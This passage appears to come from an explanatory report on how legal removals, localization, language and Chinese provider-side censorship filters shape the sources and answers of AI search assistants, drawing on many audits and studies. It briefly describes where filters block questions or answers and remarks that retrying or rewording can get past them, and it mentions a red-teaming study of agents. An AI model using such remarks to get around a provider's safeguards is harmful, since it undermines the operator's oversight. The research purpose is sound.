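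Suggestions were also missing from the Windows Start menu and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that uses Bing's data. This didn't remove any search results, and Citizen Lab knew of no Chinese political censorship of Bing's results in Canada. In June 2021, however, Bing's image search had returned nothing for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square, even in the United States. Microsoft blamed human error. A similar mistake could hide results from an agent outside China.

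### Removals under European law and elsewhere

Search engines outside China also remove results to comply with the law, but they usually remove particular pages or sites instead of restricting every query that contains a keyword. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* describes Bing as balancing access to information against other interests, such as privacy and safety.

In the European Union, people can ask a search engine to remove results from searches for their name. The EU's Court of Justice established this right in 2014, in a case about old newspaper notices of a Spanish man's debts. The right covers information that is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public interest outweighs the person's privacy. The right to erasure in the EU's data protection regulation now supports such requests. In the first five years after the ruling, people asked Google to delist about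 3.2 million web addresses, and it refused more than half.

When a search engine delists a page from results for a person's name, the page stays online, and searches that don't use the name can still find it. An agent checking a businessman's past might miss an article when searching for his name but find it by searching for the company and the court case. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law doesn't require search engines to delist results worldwide, so a search for his name from Virginia may still return the article.

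In March 2022, EU sanctions banned companies from distributing, or helping to distribute, material from the Russian state-controlled outlets RT and Sputnik. The European Commission told Google that the ban covered search results. The EU later extended the ban to other outlets, including RIA Novosti in 2024 and Lenta in 2025.

The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel in July 2022, accepting that the channel had supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine with propaganda. The European Federation of Journalists had objected that regulating the media was a matter for member states. Such bans may make it hard for an agent searching from the EU to find what the banned outlets published, even if the user only wants to know Russia's official position.

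Governments and courts demand removals on grounds such as defamation, national security and the sale of illegal goods. Google publishes counts of these demands, and Russia has sent the most. Russian law also requires search engines to leave out sites on the state's blocklist, and the regulator fined Google in 2018 for failing to comply.

By late 2024, copyright holders had asked Google to remove more than 10 billion web addresses from its search results, mostly for pirated material. When Google removes a result for copyright, it often puts a notice below the remaining results with a link to the complaint. A search tool that passes on only titles, addresses and extracts will leave out that notice.

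### Which search indexes AI assistants use

A removal affects an agent only if the agent's search service applies it. Google's Gemini searches Google's index, and Microsoft's Copilot uses Bing's. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* introduced Web IQ, a service that supplies AI systems with short passages from the web. Web IQ relies on Bing's crawling, and Search Engine Land reported that it also uses Bing's index. Microsoft says the same infrastructure serves both Copilot and ChatGPT.

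ChatGPT draws on several indexes, since OpenAI has its own search crawler and sometimes sends queries to outside providers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as a provider for those customers. Workspaces for healthcare organizations don't use Bing.

*ChatGPT built its own search index*, by Rudzki, gives a more detailed account. Rudzki works for Peec AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI search. Between May 21 and July 21, 2026, the data that ChatGPT sent to users' browsers included labels showing where its search results came from. One label, "Labrador", apparently referred to OpenAI's own index, which has separate parts for news, law, medicine and other subjects. The other three labels referred to services that copy results from search engines.

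Rudzki also describes a test of whether ChatGPT uses Google. A colleague asked ChatGPT about a website that normally had no search traffic, and Google's tool for site owners recorded a jump in traffic on the days of the test. Earlier tests covered by PPC Land found that ChatGPT's results were much closer to Google's than to Bing's. These tests are good evidence that some queries reach Google, but they don't show how many.

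OpenAI has been trying to rely less on outside providers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in Google's antitrust trial that OpenAI began building its own index in 2023 and hoped to answer 80 percent of queries from it by the end of that year. He also said that, even with Google's data, it would take at least five years to find out whether OpenAI could answer all queries from its own index.

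Claude uses Brave, a smaller search engine with its own index. In *Anthropic Trust Center*, Willison (2025) had Claude search for facts about pelicans and got the same ten results as on Brave. A July 2026 copy of Anthropic's supplier list, kept by ConductAtlas (2026), still names Brave for web search. It also names TurboPuffer, which provides search databases, so Anthropic may also search some stored material of its own, but the list doesn't describe what TurboPuffer does for Claude.

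| Assistant | Search index in 2026 | Removals it may inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google | Google's legal removals for the place the search comes from |
| Copilot | Bing | Bing's legal removals, and possibly its Chinese rules for users in China |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own, Bing, copied Google results and others | Different removals depending on which source answers the query |
| Claude | Brave, possibly with stored material | Brave's removals, but not those made only by Google or Bing |

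When an AI agent uses results copied from Google, the location of the service that copies them may matter more than the user's location. A service that searches Google from Germany could miss results delisted in Europe, even if the person using ChatGPT is in Canada.

None of these assistants is known to rely on Baidu or Sogou. Chinese search rules can still affect them if an agent opens Baidu in a browser, perhaps to find local reporting. The rules might also apply if an assistant's request to Bing gives the user's location as mainland China. Citizen Lab tested Bing's public website, so its studies don't show how Bing handles a location sent by an AI company.

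If the government in the dam example ordered Google to hide the exiles' article from users in the country, Gemini might miss it there, while Claude might still find it through Brave. If a domestic platform had deleted the witnesses' posts before anyone copied them, neither assistant could find them.

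## How location and language change the sources AI search cites

Search results can also differ between countries even when nobody has removed anything. One cause is localization, which usually helps the user. Someone in Boise, Idaho, who asks about the sales tax on a car needs Idaho's rate, not New York's.

Localization differs from censorship because the pages it ranks lower stay in the index, and a user can often find them by naming another place or asking in another language. But it can still keep the exiles' report on the dam out of an answer, even if the government never asked the search company to remove the report.

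### How a place gets into a search

A user's location can affect a search in two ways. The model can write the place into its query, or the search service can receive the location separately and adjust the results.

In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) gave the user's location as Boise. When they asked ChatGPT for "credit unions in my area", it searched for "credit unions Boise Idaho area branches near Boise Idaho". When they asked when to plant tomatoes, its query named no place, but it cited gardening advice from Oregon State University, in a neighboring state.

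A developer can see the search queries a model writes, but not how the search service adjusts the results. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the record of a search usually includes the queries, so a place name in a query is easy to spot. If the service ranks local pages higher on its own, the record contains only an ordinary query and the URLs it led to.

### Separating location from chance

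AI search often cites different sources even when the same question is repeated from the same location. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran thousands of English queries twice, about two months apart. For Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results, 18 percent of the pages linked in either run appeared in both, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary results.

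The web changed over those two months, but answers also vary within minutes. When the researchers repeated a set of yes-or-no questions after five minutes, 9 to 27 percent of the answers switched between yes, no and mixed, depending on the system. This happened even though the researchers set the models' randomness to its lowest level wherever they could. Someone who asks the same question once in Paris and once in Lagos will therefore probably see different sources even if location has no effect.

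Chen and Koudas dealt with this by sending every request twice. They compared the websites cited in two answers using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources in the two answers together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An overlap of 1 means the two answers cite the same sources, and 0 means they share none. The localization index is the average overlap of identical requests minus the average overlap between places.

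Suppose two identical requests about the dam come from Canada, and each answer cites four sources, three of which appear in both. Together the two answers cite five distinct sources, so their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The same request from inside the country returns an answer with two sources, one of which is also in the first Canadian answer. Together these two answers also cite five distinct sources, so their overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The localization index is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

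An index of zero means location makes no difference beyond the usual variation. An index of 0.4 does not mean 40 percent of the sources changed. The index cannot exceed the overlap between sources cited for identical requests, so a system that rarely repeats its sources will have a low index even if it localizes heavily.

### What ChatGPT and Gemini respond to

Chen and Koudas wrote 300 questions in English on commercial topics such as finance, travel and public services. A hundred were about finding something nearby ("best plumber near me"). Another hundred had answers that depend on location ("how much is sales tax on a car"), and the rest had nothing to do with location ("best robot vacuum"). None of the questions named a location.

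In one experiment, the researchers sent the questions to ChatGPT from a single network and changed only the declared location. They used 15 American cities plus London, Toronto, Sydney and Dublin, and also tried declaring no location. In the other, they declared no location and changed the network location instead, sending the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini from their own connection in Canada and through VPNs in New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They collected 31,200 answers in total.

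| What the researchers changed | Index: nearby services | Index: other place-dependent questions | Index: questions unrelated to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, declared location, two US cities | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, declared location, two countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, network location, two countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, network location, two countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

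ChatGPT's sources changed with the user's declared location but not with the network. In a pilot test, declaring the user's coordinates had no effect on Gemini, but its sources changed with the country of the network. The city made no difference to Gemini, as the index between New York and Los Angeles was 0.00.

Gemini's sources changed by country even for questions like the one about robot vacuums. The index for these questions was 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.27). Gemini included the country's name in its search queries for only 4 percent of these answers, so Google's search service probably accounts for most of the difference.

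The researchers also repeated the Canadian session three days later to check whether the results were changing over time. The index between the two sessions was at most 0.05, far too small to explain the differences between countries.

ChatGPT cited different sources for different cities, even when the cities were close together. For questions about nearby services, the index was 0.13 between American cities less than 1,000 kilometers apart and 0.14 between those more than 3,000 kilometers apart. In American cities, 79 percent of its answers to these questions cited a source that named the city or state. The businesses it recommended also changed with location. Answers to identical requests shared 23 percent of the businesses they named, while answers to requests from two declared locations shared only 4 percent.

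Among the place-dependent questions, the index between American cities also varied by subject. It was 0.57 for public services, where ChatGPT cited each state's government sites, and 0.02 for telecoms and utilities, where it relied on national sources. Each figure comes from just ten questions, so both are rough.

ChatGPT named the place in all of its searches for nearby services and in 48 percent of its searches for the other place-dependent questions. For pairs of answers in which neither answer's queries named its location, the index was still 0.17 (interval 0.09 to 0.25), which is evidence that the search service itself localizes results. For pairs in which both answers' queries named the place, the index was 0.37. The wording of the queries may not explain the whole difference, because ChatGPT probably names the place mainly when the question depends on it most.

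### Which location the service receives

When a company builds an app on one of these models, its servers usually send the requests, so the requests come from the servers' network location. If the company calls Gemini from a data center in Ireland, a user in Kenya may get sources chosen for Ireland.

Google's *Grounding with Google Search*, by contrast, explains that developers can customize results for a user's location by supplying a latitude and longitude. But it covers Google's cloud platform for businesses, which may behave differently from the service Chen and Koudas tested. Their pilot might also have missed an effect of location on some kinds of question.

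OpenAI's search tool returns American results when a developer doesn't set a location. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA when using the web tool*, turning on the tool adds the sentence "The user is in an estimated location of United States" to the model's instructions. One reply called this expected and advised developers to set the location themselves. The developer who started the thread found that sending a location setting with no country removes the sentence.

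This default affected Chen and Koudas's results. Without a declared location, ChatGPT responded to 63 percent of the questions about nearby services by asking for a ZIP code or city. When it searched, its sources overlapped more with those for American cities (0.25) than with those for other countries (0.10). A user in the country with the collapsed dam could therefore get mostly American sources from one app and mostly local ones from another, even though both run the same model.

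Unlike the developer service in these tests, ChatGPT's own app uses the network location. Users can also turn on device location sharing, which is off by default.

The study is good evidence of which signal each developer service used in October 2026. It is much weaker evidence of how much the sources for a question about a dam would change, because all its questions were commercial and in English, and every declared location was in an English-speaking country. The researchers mostly used small models, although the full-size GPT-5.4 localized at least as strongly on a sample of 60 questions. VPN addresses belong to data centers, so Gemini might still distinguish between cities for people on home connections.

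### Location and news

Kirsten and colleagues did include political queries. In September 2025, they sent the same English queries from the United States and Germany and found only minor differences in the range of sources and the topics covered. This is compatible with the result for Gemini, because they compared the general character of the sources, not how many sources the answers to each question shared. Two answers can cite the same number of news sites without sharing any. The main difference they noticed was that Google produced an AI Overview for 81 percent of the queries from the United States and 65 percent of those from Germany.

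*Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines did, even when researchers told the models the user's country. The models included Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity's Sonar. Declaring a location therefore doesn't guarantee local sources, at least with these older models.

Whether more local news would help depends on how free the country's press is. Local reporters in a country with a free press usually know the most about a dam collapse, and an answer that relies on foreign outlets may miss their work. But if the government controls the press, ten more local sources might only repeat the official figure of nine deaths.

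### Asking in another language

Language and location often change together, since most people who ask in Japanese are in Japan. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) varied them separately and concluded that the language of a question determines which market's products an AI system recommends. The interface returned no citations, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the recommendations differed because the search found different pages or because of the model itself.

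Studies that do record citations have found large differences between languages. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper that Koudas co-wrote, translated 100 shopping queries into five languages and compared the websites that each system cited. Chen and Koudas report that the systems differed in how much their sources changed from one language to another.

*Sources of Truth* (2026) covers mental health questions in seven languages. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English but only 4.3 in Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. It cited no sources in 33 percent of its Twi answers and 23 percent of its Japanese ones. Perplexity cited between 8.6 and 10.2 sources on average in every language, so a shortage of online material can't be the only reason for ChatGPT's lower numbers.

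The same study shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a local source. Only 3.3 percent of the citations in Twi and Nepali answers went to websites with a national domain ending, such as .gh for Ghana, compared with 38 percent for Japanese and Spanish. Counting pages in the user's language on other sites raised the share of suitable sources from 2.5 to 37.6 percent for Twi and from 11.3 to 46.2 percent for Spanish. Spanish answers often cited the Spanish pages of U.S. government sites, which people in Bolivia can read but which may describe services that don't exist there.

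### Baidu and Google

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, compared the AI overviews of the two search engines. They machine-translated into Chinese 500 English queries that people had typed into Bing. Most were everyday questions, such as where the Amur leopard lives. A Chinese speaker on the team checked 100 of the translations and accepted all of them.

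Between June 20 and July 10, 2026, the researchers sent the Chinese and English versions of each query to both Google and Baidu. Google produced an overview for about 97 percent of the queries in each language. Baidu produced one for 82 percent of the Chinese queries but only 4 percent of the English ones. Baidu's English overviews were too few to analyze, so the researchers compared the other three combinations of search engine and language.

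They pooled the websites that appeared in each combination's overviews and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the pools. They also compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

| Overviews compared | Shared websites | Distinct websites | Jaccard overlap | Median similarity of answers |
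|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Chinese, Google in English | 179 | 5,341 | 0.034 | 0.791 |
| Baidu in Chinese, Google in Chinese | 103 | 3,183 | 0.032 | 0.813 |
| Baidu in Chinese, Google in English | 25 | 3,095 | 0.008 | 0.701 |

These overlaps are small partly because the pools differ in size. Baidu's overviews cited 443 websites, while Google's cited 2,843 in Chinese. Even if all of Baidu's websites had also appeared in Google's Chinese overviews, the overlap would have been only 0.16. The share of Baidu's websites that also appeared on Google is easier to interpret. It was 23 percent (103 of 443) for Google's Chinese overviews and about 6 percent for its English ones. The researchers did not repeat identical requests, so we cannot tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

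Baidu's overviews also relied much more heavily on a few websites than Google's did. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a search engine cites every website equally often and approaches 1 when nearly all the citations go to one. It was 0.895 for Baidu, 0.500 for Google in Chinese and 0.462 for Google in English. One website received 27.1 percent of Baidu's citations, while the most-cited website on Google in Chinese received 6.6 percent.

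The websites Baidu's overviews cited most were mainly Baidu's own services, including its encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, and its question-and-answer site, Baidu Zhidao. The study counted these as separate websites, so it understates how much Baidu relied on a single company. An average Baidu overview listed 15 different websites, only slightly fewer than Google's, and a user could easily mistake them for 15 independent sources even though several belong to Baidu.

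This reliance on Baidu's own services matters more for sensitive subjects. Citizen Lab found censorship rules on both Baidu's search engine and Baidu Zhidao, so an overview that cites Baidu's own services draws on material that Baidu has filtered. But the study that found the low overlap used mostly harmless queries, and its result is not evidence that Baidu was censoring them.

The answers were much more alike than their sources. This is reassuring for ordinary factual questions, since many websites can support the same correct answer. But the program compared general meaning, not accuracy, and it processed only the opening part of longer answers. Two overviews that described the same dam collapse in nearly the same words could get a high score even if one gave nine deaths and the other 140.

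The researchers ran everything from Milan, signed in to a Google account with the interface set to English, so users in mainland China may see different results from Baidu. They had too few English overviews from Baidu to separate the effect of the platform from that of the language. Google's English and Chinese overviews come closest to a test of language alone, and they had about as little in common as the Chinese overviews from Google and Baidu.

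### State-controlled outlets in native-language answers

Language may also affect how often AI systems cite state-controlled outlets. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) compared the outlets AI systems cite with those people visit. Their labels for state-controlled outlets come from State Media Monitor, the database behind the WorldStateMedia figures described earlier.

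They first used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few outlets dominated each country's news. The index adds up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares, so large outlets count for more. Citations were more concentrated than visits for all five AI systems in their main data, from 1.23 times as concentrated for Grok to 2.08 times for Gemini. An AI system's reliance on so few outlets makes it more important who controls them.

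The main data came from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools and counts how often AI systems cite each website. The questions it uses to count citations are mostly in English. For each country, Carragher and Carley divided the state-controlled outlets' share of citations by their share of visits. A ratio of 1 means a system cites these outlets in proportion to their audience.

The English-prompt data showed no preference for state-controlled outlets. Across 26 countries, the median ratio ranged from 0.50 for Copilot to 0.99 for Grok, and every system's 95 percent interval included 1. But the intervals were wide. ChatGPT's ratio was 0.92, with an interval of 0.36 to 2.25, so the data can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

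Carragher and Carley then used Search Arena, a collection of questions that people had asked AI systems with web search, including versions of Perplexity, Gemini and GPT-4o. About 40 percent of the questions were not in English. They selected questions that people in a country had asked in its national language and counted the citations to that country's outlets.

In these answers, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of visits (interval 1.46 to 1.87). State-controlled outlets received 16.7 percent of the citations when people asked in the national language and 6.0 percent when they asked in English, a difference of 10.7 percentage points (interval 8.4 to 12.9).

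| Country | Citations to its own outlets | To state-controlled outlets | State-controlled, relative to visits | Commercial, relative to visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| China | 689 | 158 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | 3.46 | 0.57 |
| All 16 countries | 2,961 | not given | 1.01 | 0.61 |

The overall figures suggest that the systems cited state-controlled outlets about as often as expected for their audience size, and commercial outlets of the same size less often than expected. In Russia, they cited both less than expected. The systems favored state-controlled outlets only relative to commercial ones.

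Russia and China account for most of the result. Questions in Russian led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state-controlled outlets as questions in English did, and questions in Chinese led to 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese ones. There was very little data for most other countries. The Iranian figures, for example, come from 28 citations, only one of them to a state-controlled outlet.

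The narrow interval around 1.65 therefore makes the finding look more general than it is. When Carragher and Carley treated each of ten countries as a single observation, the systems cited state-controlled outlets at a median of 2.71 times the outlets' share of visits, but the interval ran from 0.14 to 9.87. They say that statistical claims based on Search Arena are hard to defend, and they present their findings on AI citations as hypotheses to test further.

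The questions may explain part of the difference. People chose what to ask, and someone writing in Russian may be more likely to ask about a Russian ministry's announcement, for which a state news agency is an obvious source. A fairer test would use the same system and the same questions in both languages, keep the declared location and the network location the same, and repeat each request to measure chance variation.

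If the effect is real, the supply of news in each language is a likely cause. Li and colleagues, who built WorldStateMedia, point out that state media is usually free to read, plentiful and available in many languages. A search in the language of the country with the collapsed dam may find dozens of state-controlled articles that give nine deaths and only one exile site that gives 140. The same search in English might first return reports from foreign news agencies that quote both figures.

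## Filters between search and answer in Chinese AI services

Even if a search returns the exiles' report on the dam, the company running the AI service can still block the answer. Chinese services do this with filters, separate programs that check the text going into and coming out of the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues located these filters in five services.

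### Four points where a service can stop an answer

A chat service with search receives a question, decides whether to search, collects results and writes an answer, which it sends to the user's browser a few words at a time. A filter can act at four points in this process.

| Point of the block | What the browser has already received | Services that blocked there |
|---|---|---|
| On the question | Nothing | All five, though Baidu-Chat only once |
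| Before search results return | The search terms | Baidu-Chat |
| After search results return | Links to the sources found | Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi |
| During or after writing | Part or all of the answer, plus any links | All five |

If someone asked about the dam, its name might trigger a filter on the question, and the service would never search. The exiles' headline might trigger a filter that runs after the search. A filter on the answer might stop the model only when it reached the number 140.

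Users often can't tell these cases apart. When DeepSeek blocks a question, the page shows a short refusal without any warning, which looks just like a refusal the model learned in training.

### Why Chinese providers add filters

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or is "fake and harmful".

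Under the measures, a provider counts as the producer of whatever its model writes. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, correct the model with further training, and report to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had filed by October 31, 2026, and 955 apps built on filed models had registered.

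Training alone is a risky way to meet these duties, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, was dismissed. One answer denied the dismissal and called it a normal rotation of officials. The other four cited the official announcement and reports of an affair. A company that could lose its service over a wrong answer has good reason to add a separate program that checks the text.

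*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on November 1, 2025 and covers both training and filters. Providers should make safety a main measure of quality during training. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks before any further processing. A model that barely passes could therefore produce prohibited content in one test answer out of ten, leaving an output filter to catch it.

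The standard also requires providers to check user input with keywords, classification models or other means. Its reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. Providers must suspend service to users who keep entering prohibited material, so an agent that repeatedly retries a blocked question could lose access.

In tests under the standard, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model that refused everything political would also fail. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft these rules. According to the introduction to Georgetown University's English translation, the stricter rules may be hard to enforce in such a competitive industry.

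### How the researchers found the filters

Ablove and colleagues compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions with the help of three experts on Chinese information controls. They prepared each question in English, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), for a total of 240. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, all with search turned on.

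A program opened a new chat on each service's website, typed a question and saved the answer shown on the screen. It asked every question five times between March 9 and 16, 2025. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service so they could compare what the server sent with what the screen showed. When they asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page ended up showing only an error and a content warning.

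The traffic also contained labels that users never see. DeepSeek normally marks the end of an answer with "stop", but it marked blocked answers with "content_filter". Qwen's error messages showed whether the block occurred at the "input" or "output" stage. Baidu-Chat and Doubao sent no explicit errors, so the researchers had to identify blocks by combining other signs, such as a pop-up suggesting a change of subject when no answer had begun.

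### How much each service blocked

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

These figures count every question that a service blocked in at least one of the five runs, so they are higher than the chance of a block on a single attempt. Baidu-Chat blocked 78 percent of the questions at least once, but only 42 percent of its runs (504 of 1,200). A question that a filter stops 30 percent of the time would have an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of being blocked at least once in five runs, even though most attempts succeed.

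The researchers chose questions likely to provoke censorship, so the totals are not blocking rates for everyday use. The totals also leave out refusals and slanted answers that came from the model itself, so Doubao's low total doesn't mean it answered the other 226 questions freely.

Kimi blocked after a search more often than Baidu-Chat or DeepSeek did. It had 121 such blocks across 30 questions, 31.5 percent of all its blocks. Baidu-Chat blocked 69 runs after the search results arrived and 38 before. DeepSeek seldom blocked at either point.

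When a service blocks an answer after searching, it has already sent the links to the browser. Kimi found an average of 27 links per question, and DeepSeek found 18. Some led to sites that the Great Firewall blocks, including Wikipedia and the New York Times. A service can find sources that people in mainland China can't open, then withhold the answer based on them.

### Consistent input filters and erratic output filters

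When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question, it did so in all five runs. Each blocked question contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own, which suggests that the filters match keywords. All four services blocked two questions in both simplified and traditional Chinese: what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and what "May 35th", a coded way to write June 4, means.

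When asked in English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty before it searched, but it answered both in full more than half the time when they were asked in Chinese.

Output filters were far less predictable. Ablove and colleagues recorded 349 questions whose answers a service blocked while writing them or afterward, counting a question once for each service that did so. Only 29 of these, or 8 percent, were blocked this way in all five runs, probably because the model words its answer differently each time and the filter reacts only to certain words. An answer about who leads China nearly always contains Xi Jinping's name, and DeepSeek blocked its answers to that question in at least four of the five runs in every language.

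Asking again may work if a service blocks an answer while generating it, but if the service blocks the question itself, only rewording is likely to help. Because the output filters are erratic, one successful answer is poor evidence that a service permits a topic.

When Baidu-Chat's output filter acted on an answer, the server still sent the complete text, but the page displayed only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two. An agent reading the page in a browser could easily mistake this fragment for the whole answer.

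These filters also affect users abroad. In February 2025, the researchers tested the services from public Wi-Fi networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same kinds of blocking, with the same consistency. The researchers ran all their tests outside mainland China, where the services might apply different rules.

### Whether searching causes blocks

DeepSeek answered 22.4 percent of the time after completing a search, compared with 88.3 percent after skipping one. The other services show no common pattern, so this gap is not enough to conclude that searching caused the blocks.

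| Service | Answered after completing a search | Answered without completing a search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 22.4% | 88.3% |
| Kimi | 67% | 90.9% |
| Doubao | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Qwen | 94.7% | 80% |
| Baidu-Chat | 65% | 2.2% |

All these figures exclude runs in which the service blocked the question itself. Baidu-Chat's 2.2 percent covers runs in which it chose search terms but never finished the search. That figure is low partly because a block before the results arrive also keeps the search from finishing.

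The DeepSeek comparison is hard to interpret because DeepSeek itself determined when to search. It completed a search in 15 percent of the runs that passed its input filter, or about 180 runs at most, and these probably involved different questions from the rest. For example, a question about a current leader may need a search, and the answer is likely to contain a forbidden name whether or not the model searches, while a question about the causes of the Opium Wars needs no search and is less likely to produce such a name.

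Suppose the output filter blocks 80 percent of answers about current leaders and 10 percent of answers about the nineteenth century, whether or not DeepSeek searches first. If DeepSeek searches only when asked about leaders, it will answer 20 percent of the time after a search and 90 percent without one. That is close to the real result, even though searching has no effect in this example.

Searching may still cause some of the blocks, since results can introduce sensitive names into an answer. A search also adds a stage at which a filter can block the response, but DeepSeek blocked only 4.1 percent of its completed searches right after the search, compared with 73.5 percent during or after writing. To measure the effect of searching, researchers would need to ask the same questions many times with search turned on and off, instead of letting the service choose.

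### An agent that failed partway through its task

A filter on a hosted model can also interrupt an agent that doesn't use a Chinese chat website. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent, Quinn, used Kimi K2.5 through Moonshot's own service.

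A researcher asked Quinn about a Hong Kong court sentencing the media owner Jimmy Lai to 20 years in prison. In its notes, Quinn had gathered the charges, Lai's age and foreign governments' reactions. The notes then broke off partway through a line about what the ruling meant, and the message "An unknown error occurred" appeared before Quinn started its reply.

The same error appeared when a researcher asked about a paper on topics that language models refuse to discuss, but this time Quinn had written part of a reply before it broke off. On a second attempt, the reply got further, then switched to a Chinese sentence saying that Quinn couldn't answer for the time being and suggesting another topic, after which the error appeared again.

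This case shows that an agent can find the information it needs and still fail to deliver it, with an error message that gives no reason. One case can't establish how often this happens. Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures to Moonshot's API, and the Chinese sentence makes some kind of censorship very likely. However, they don't report sending the same material to Kimi K2.5 through another company, which would have helped distinguish a filter from the model's own behavior. The agents' software was also unreliable during the study, so an unexplained error alone would be weak evidence of censorship.

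### Newer tests with retrieved documents

Stronger evidence about Moonshot's service comes from *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), which tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports. For each question, a program retrieved five passages from the report and sent them to every model with the question. The questions were purely financial, so any political material came from the passages.

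Eight of the models came from Chinese companies. The final data contained 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts (0.08 percent), all from these models. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. DeepSeek's service returned the error "Content Exists Risk". GLM 5, a Zhipu AI model, refused questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong.

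Moonshot's own API refused 20 questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but Kimi answered all 20 when Spörer sent identical requests through another company's service. The model and the passages were the same, so the refusals probably weren't built into the model. The other company reportedly passed the requests on to Moonshot's systems, and Spörer doesn't establish why the route still mattered. Six of the 20 refusals involved Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

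The overall refusal rate is tiny, but annual reports rarely discuss politics. An agent that sends news articles to the same services would probably be refused more often. Spörer also accessed three of the Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, only through other companies, so the lack of refusals from those models doesn't show that their makers' own services have no filters.

These results are more recent than the five-service study, but they can't be used to update its totals because they cover different questions and use APIs instead of chat websites. All five services were already changing in early 2025. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that, according to the regulator, Doubao, Qwen and other services had tightened their review of training material and output. The campaign behind these changes targeted false information, impersonation, violent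 or vulgar content and harm to minors, so it is unclear whether political filters changed too.

Repeating the same questions regularly is one way to track such changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that does this for DeepSeek's API and OpenAI's models.

### Hosted services and open weights

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with powerful enough computers can download and run these open-weight models. The user then chooses the search tool, and the company that made the model cannot filter the question, the results or the answer.

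Running a model's weights privately doesn't remove refusals learned in training. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model either refused or met with a stock statement praising China, and found that this behavior persists when people run R1 themselves. DeepSeek-V3, hosted on Microsoft's cloud, responded this way to only 13.4 percent of the prompts. The comparison makes R1 look worse than a neutral set of questions would, because the set contains only prompts that R1 had failed to answer properly. Even so, the difference shows that open-weight models from one company can vary a great deal. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported restrictions in Qwen on subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

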